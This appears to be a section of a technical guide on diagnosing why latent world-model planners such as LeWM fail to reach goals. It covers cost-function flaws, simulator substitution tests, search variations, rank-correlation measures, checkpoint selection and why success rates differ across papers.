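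The at-least-once objective has a loophole when the classifier is unsure. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability of being at the goal at step $t$, the formula for arriving at least once is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t).$$

Suppose a plan's probability of reaching the goal is computed as $1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the agent is at the goal at step $t$. An agent that stands for 50 steps in a place with $p_t=0.1$ then scores $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. The formula treats the steps as 50 independent chances, but if the place is not the goal at one step, it is not the goal at the next. Using the highest single $p_t$ as the score fixes this, because standing still no longer raises it.

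The designer can also make the goal test check how a plan reaches the goal. The test can require staying at the goal for several consecutive steps, which rules out passing through it at speed. If the hand might hide the object, the test can require the plan to end with the hand out of the camera's view.

Safety limits can also be too strict. Luo and colleagues tried withholding reward from any run that moved an object the instruction didn't name. This failed on the drawer task because successful runs also nudge the other drawers. Recordings of acceptable runs show how much incidental movement to allow.

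The limits cover only the side effects that the designer lists and the model can predict. A model trained only on images has no force readings to learn from, so it can't reliably limit how hard the gripper squeezes. The designer has to add force measurements to the training data or enforce the limit in the gripper's controller.

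## Testing whether the planner reaches the goal and finding the fault

A planner can pass its own goal test without reaching the goal, so a designer should check separately whether the agent has arrived. In simulation, the designer can use the true positions of the agent and the objects. With a real robot, the designer can use a second camera or have a person check. If the agent often misses the goal, the following steps narrow down the cause.

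| Step | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure success by distance to the goal | High for near goals, low for distant ones | Cost or horizon |
| | Low even for near goals | Predictions, goal test or postponed arrival |
| 2. Plot the cost against the true steps to the goal | Flat stretches or dips far from the goal | Cost |
| 3. Replace the model with the simulator | Success rises | Predictions |
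| | Success stays low | Cost or search |
| 4. Search more, or with another method | Success rises | Search |
| 5. Execute a fixed set of candidate plans and compare true outcomes with predicted costs | No candidate gets close to the goal | Search or horizon |
| | Good candidates have high predicted costs | Cost or predictions |

### Success at each distance

An average success rate can hide failures on distant goals. In tests by You et al., the usual LeWM planner solved 62% of TwoRoom problems on average, but its success rate fell from 91.4% with goals 25 recorded steps away to 65.9% at 50 steps and 27.3% at 75. Recorded steps are only a rough measure of distance, because the recorded agent may have wandered. When the same problems were sorted by the length of the shortest open path, the planner solved 99.8% of the nearest fifth and 7.6% of the farthest.

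The designer should leave out problems that are already solved at the start. In 38% of randomly drawn Cube problems, the cube is within the permitted distance of its target before the arm moves. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* that random actions succeed on Cube 48% of the time.

The success rate also depends on whether the agent has to stay at the goal. On PushT with goals 75 steps away, Li and colleagues found that the planner met the success condition at some point in 16.0% of episodes, but still met it at the end in only 4.7%.

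At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 episodes and about 6 with 300. Running both planners on the same starts and goals makes a comparison more precise.

### The cost and the information behind it

For step 2, the designer encodes real images, so prediction errors can't affect the result. In TwoRoom, the designer can place the dot at every position on a grid. For tasks with too many states to test this way, You's group took 10,000 recorded frames and compared cost with physical distance for every pair. Latent distance levels off in all four of their tasks (see the section on distance measures).

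If the plot shows a fault, a linear regression from latents to positions can show whether the encoder has lost the position information or the cost doesn't measure it properly. Planning can still fail when the latents decode well. After one epoch of training on PushT, a linear readout explained 90% of the variation in the true state for both LeWM and a modified version, DA-LeWM. But with the same planner, LeWM succeeded in 49.3% of episodes and DA-LeWM in 92.7%.

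### The simulator in place of the model

For step 3, You et al. ran every candidate plan to its last action in a copy of the simulator, then rendered the final image and encoded it with the usual encoder. They did not change the cost or the search. The copy has to start from exactly the same state as the agent. On PushT, setting the positions was not enough to restore the physics engine's state, so they reset the copy and replayed all the episode's earlier actions.

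They tested both latent distance and NGC, their cost based on shortest paths between recorded latents. Each row of the table covers 100 problems. They omitted Reacher because NGC with the learned model already solved every problem there at the two longer distances.

| Task and steps to the goal | Latent distance, learned model | Latent distance, simulator | NGC, learned model | NGC, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
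| TwoRoom, 25 | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 50 | 65% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 25 | 44% | 56% | 59% | 76% |
| Cube, 50 | 44% | 52% | 53% | 71% |
| Cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT, 25 | 90% | 94% | 88% | 95% |
| PushT, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| PushT, 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

On Cube at 100 steps, exact predictions alone add 7 percentage points to the success rate and the better cost alone adds 19, but together they add 43. Better predictions have little effect while the cost is bad. A small gain from replacing the model with the simulator therefore doesn't show that the model is sound, and the test is worth repeating after improving the cost. Even with both changes, the planner fails on 26% of these Cube problems and on 64% of the most distant PushT problems. These failures may come from the search or from NGC itself,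 which handles contact between objects poorly.

In TwoRoom, with latent distance as the cost, the planner succeeded less often with exact predictions from the simulator than with the learned model. At 25 steps, 14 problems were solved by only one of the two versions, and the learned-model version solved 11 of them. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 17. In all 11, the planner with exact predictions left the dot beside the doorway, 32 to 68 pixels from the goal. On a straight line from there to the goal, the latent distance rises before it falls, so when predictions are exact, staying has a lower cost than starting to move along that line. You's group suggests that the learned model's prediction errors sometimes made the cost of moving on appear lower. Lower success with the simulator than with the learned model can therefore indicate a fault in the cost.

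### More search and different search

For step 4, You's group used the learned model and varied the number of candidates per round from 60 to 1,200 at the longest distance in each task. Increasing the number from the usual 300 to 1,200 raised success with latent distance by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task. On one of Li and colleagues' sets of difficult TwoRoom goals, success stayed at 2.5% when they increased the search from 300 candidates and 10 rounds to 1,000 candidates and 20 rounds.

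A larger search of the same kind may still miss plans that another method would find. In *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions*, Lee, Suh and Lee (2026) ran the same LeWM models with two planners, MPPI and CEM. On PushT, MPPI succeeded in 65.3% of episodes and CEM in 88.9%. In a task where a cup has to catch a ball, MPPI succeeded in 16.1% and CEM in 38.1%, but on Cube their success rates were almost equal. A designer who had tried only MPPI on PushT might have blamed the model for failures caused by the search.

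### Whether the cost puts plans in the right order

Wang and colleagues propose two measures for step 5. The first, the Plan-Real Spearman, is the rank correlation between a plan's predicted cost and its true final distance from the goal. To compute it, they draw 64 random plans for each of 30 pairs of start and goal, execute every plan in the simulator to measure the true distance, and average the correlation over the pairs. The second, the CEM-stage Spearman, is the same correlation for candidates from a real search, taken at the start, after 15 rounds, and among the 30 elites of the last round.

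Several versions of LeWM were compared on PushT, all with latent distance as the cost. One version lacks the penalty that keeps the latents spread out. Another is also trained to recover the action from two successive latents. DA-LeWM keeps that extra task and adds a second, predicting the demonstrator's action from the current and goal latents.

| Model | Random plans | Start of search | Round 15 | Final elites | Success |
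|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 49.3% |
| LeWM without the penalty | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 2.0% |
| LeWM with action recovery | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 92.7% |

The measure clearly identifies the collapsed model, whose cost is nearly the same for every plan. It is less useful for choosing between working models. The last two versions have almost the same rank agreement, but their success rates differ by 29 percentage points. The measure is also noisy, since LeWM's value for random plans is 0.28 on one set of pairs and 0.40 on another (first two columns).

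Agreement among the final elites is close to zero for every model, including the one that succeeds in 92.7% of episodes. Low agreement at that stage therefore does not by itself show a fault, since the remaining plans may all be good enough. The designer has to execute some of them to find out.

A bound in the paper helps explain why agreement falls as the search narrows. Let $c$ be a plan's true distance from the goal and $\hat c$ its predicted latent distance. Suppose that the encoder stretches true distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and that the predicted latent is off by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

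$$\mu c - \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat c \;\le\; Lc + \varepsilon,$$

so plan $i$ is sure to rank ahead of a worse plan $j$ if $\mu c_j > L c_i + 2\varepsilon$. With $\mu=1$, $L=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the cost correctly ranks a plan that ends 10 units from the goal ahead of one that ends 20 units away, because 20 exceeds 17. For plans that end 2 and 4 units away, the condition fails, because 4 is less than 5.

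A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Suppose 64 plans are in the right order except that the worst one has the lowest predicted cost. With $d_i$ for the difference between a plan's two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\,(63^2+63)}{64\cdot4095} \approx 0.91,$$

yet a planner that picks the cheapest plan picks the worst. Li and colleagues therefore also record where the selected plan ends. In addition, they note the rank that the cost gives to the truly best candidate. On their distant TwoRoom goals, latent distance had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the true path length and placed the best of 300 candidates behind 39% of the others, on average. With their learned distance, TRM, the correlation was 0.58 and the best candidate was in the top 6%. The candidates were the same in both cases, so the search had found better plans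 that latent distance ranked too low.

Wang's group measured a correlation of 0.55 with latent distance for nearby TwoRoom goals. The two groups used different trained models, but the difference between their results suggests measuring rank agreement separately for near and distant goals.

The true distance has to reflect the task too. On PushT, Wang's group adds up squared differences in position, velocity and block angle without weights. An angle error of 20 degrees, enough to fail, counts as 0.35, while a position error of 20 pixels counts as 20, so the block's angle barely affects the measure. On Cube, random plans rarely touch the cube, and in some sets 63 of the 64 plans left it in the same place. Because of these ties, Wang's group does not report a correlation for that task.

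### Choosing among saved models

Training produces a series of saved models, called checkpoints, from which the designer must choose one. One possible guide is prediction error on held-out recordings, which requires no trials. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) tested such guides on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*. They trained models on 872 episodes flown by people and planned with CEM, scoring plans by predicted reward rather than distance to a goal image.

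In one training run, the planner's average return peaked at 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the error on held-out data kept falling. In earlier versions of their paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed that a score computed from the model and the recordings could identify good checkpoints, but they withdrew the claim after testing more training runs. None of the 108 offline statistics they screened predicted the collapse better than could be explained by chance after trying so many. The best candidate's correlation with the outcome was 0.82 in the original runs and close to zero in 12 new ones.

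Training with the same data, settings and random seed ended with a return of about −32 on one type of graphics card and 158 on another. One successful training run is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that the designer has to test the planner by letting it act. This negative result also doesn't cover Wang's rank measures, because they require running plans in the simulator. If the designer picks the best of many checkpoints, that checkpoint's score will be partly luck, so the reported success rate should come from new episodes. For example, the best of 20 policies trained inside one LunarLander model scored 217 on the episodes used to choose it and 190 on new ones.

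### Why results from different papers rarely match

Published success rates for LeWM with latent distance on TwoRoom range from 1.7% to 98.0%. In every row below, the agent executes 25 actions before it replans.

| Result | Start and goal | Actions allowed | CEM rounds | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, as published | 25 steps apart | 50 | 10 | 87% |
| You and colleagues, released weights | 25 steps apart | 50 | 30 | 85.3% |
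| You and colleagues, own model | 25 steps apart, in different rooms | 50 | 30 | 91.4% |
| You and colleagues, own model | 75 steps apart, in different rooms | 150 | 30 | 27.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 steps apart | 50 | 30 | 98.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Half in the same room | 50 | 10 | 55.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Half in the same room, at matched straight-line distances | 50 | 10 | 1.7% |
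| Li and colleagues | As above | 150 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Shortest path of 120 to 205 pixels | 50 | 10 | 7.0% |

Li's group used the same three trained models throughout, so the difference between 55.0% and 1.7% comes entirely from the choice of starts and goals. Earlier tests by Liu and colleagues showed that the replanning interval also matters.

Copying a baseline from another paper can therefore create an apparent improvement. Wang's group reports that DA-LeWM beats LeWM by nine percentage points on TwoRoom, comparing its own result of 96.0% with the published 87% for LeWM. But the LeWM model that the group trained itself had scored 98.0% after one epoch. The group also reports that DA-LeWM did better than LeWM in a matched comparison over ten epochs, which is better evidence.

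Differences in code also make planners harder to compare across papers. Maes and colleagues count at least five recent papers that each use their own implementation of CEM. Their platform provides shared implementations, but a designer should still run the baseline and the new planner on the same problems.

### What the evidence covers

Most of this evidence comes from a few small simulated tasks and from LeWM or closely related models. The studies also used few trained models. Wang's group trained each version once for its main comparison, and Li's group used three LeWM models, which succeeded in 16%, 5% and 0% of episodes on the distant TwoRoom goals. TRM raised all three success rates by more than 80 percentage points, but the group's significance test cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with only three models. You's group took its starts and goals from the episodes used to train the model,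 so its results don't show how the planner would perform in a new environment.

There is less evidence from real robots. Maes's group explains that researchers mostly use simulators because moving a model and its controller to a real environment is expensive and technically demanding. The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues included a real robot, but a trained policy rather than a planner chose its actions. Wang's group says its findings may not extend to robots.

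On a real robot, the designer can't execute hundreds of candidates from the same starting state. As a partial substitute for step 3, the designer can encode the image the robot records after executing each plan and recompute the cost from it. If this cost is much higher than the predicted one, the prediction was wrong. If both are low but the robot is far from the goal, the cost function is wrong.

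### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a LeWM planner solves 62% of its TwoRoom problems. The designer sorts the problems by distance to the goal and finds the same success rates that You's group reported, which are 91.4% for the nearest goals, 65.9% for the middle group and 27.3% for the farthest. The planner fails most often on distant goals, so the cost and the horizon are the most likely causes.

Next, the designer plots the cost for one goal. The cost orders positions well near the goal but not over the whole floor. A linear readout still recovers the dot's position, so the encoder has kept that information.

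When the simulator replaces the learned model, success on goals 75 steps away falls from 24% to 19% on a set of 100 problems, so better predictions alone would not help. Quadrupling the number of candidate plans adds at most 3.2 percentage points. Goals this far away usually lie beyond the 25-action horizon, so the planner depends on the cost to rank plans that stop partway to the goal. Li's test on shared candidates shows that latent distance ranks such plans almost at random.

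The latent distance is at fault when the dot is far from the goal. To confirm this, the designer replaces only the cost with NGC, and success rises from 24% to 94%. In the six remaining failures, the dot gets stuck against the wall beside the doorway. The planner solves all six when it uses NGC and the simulator replaces the learned model, so those failures come from the model's predictions.
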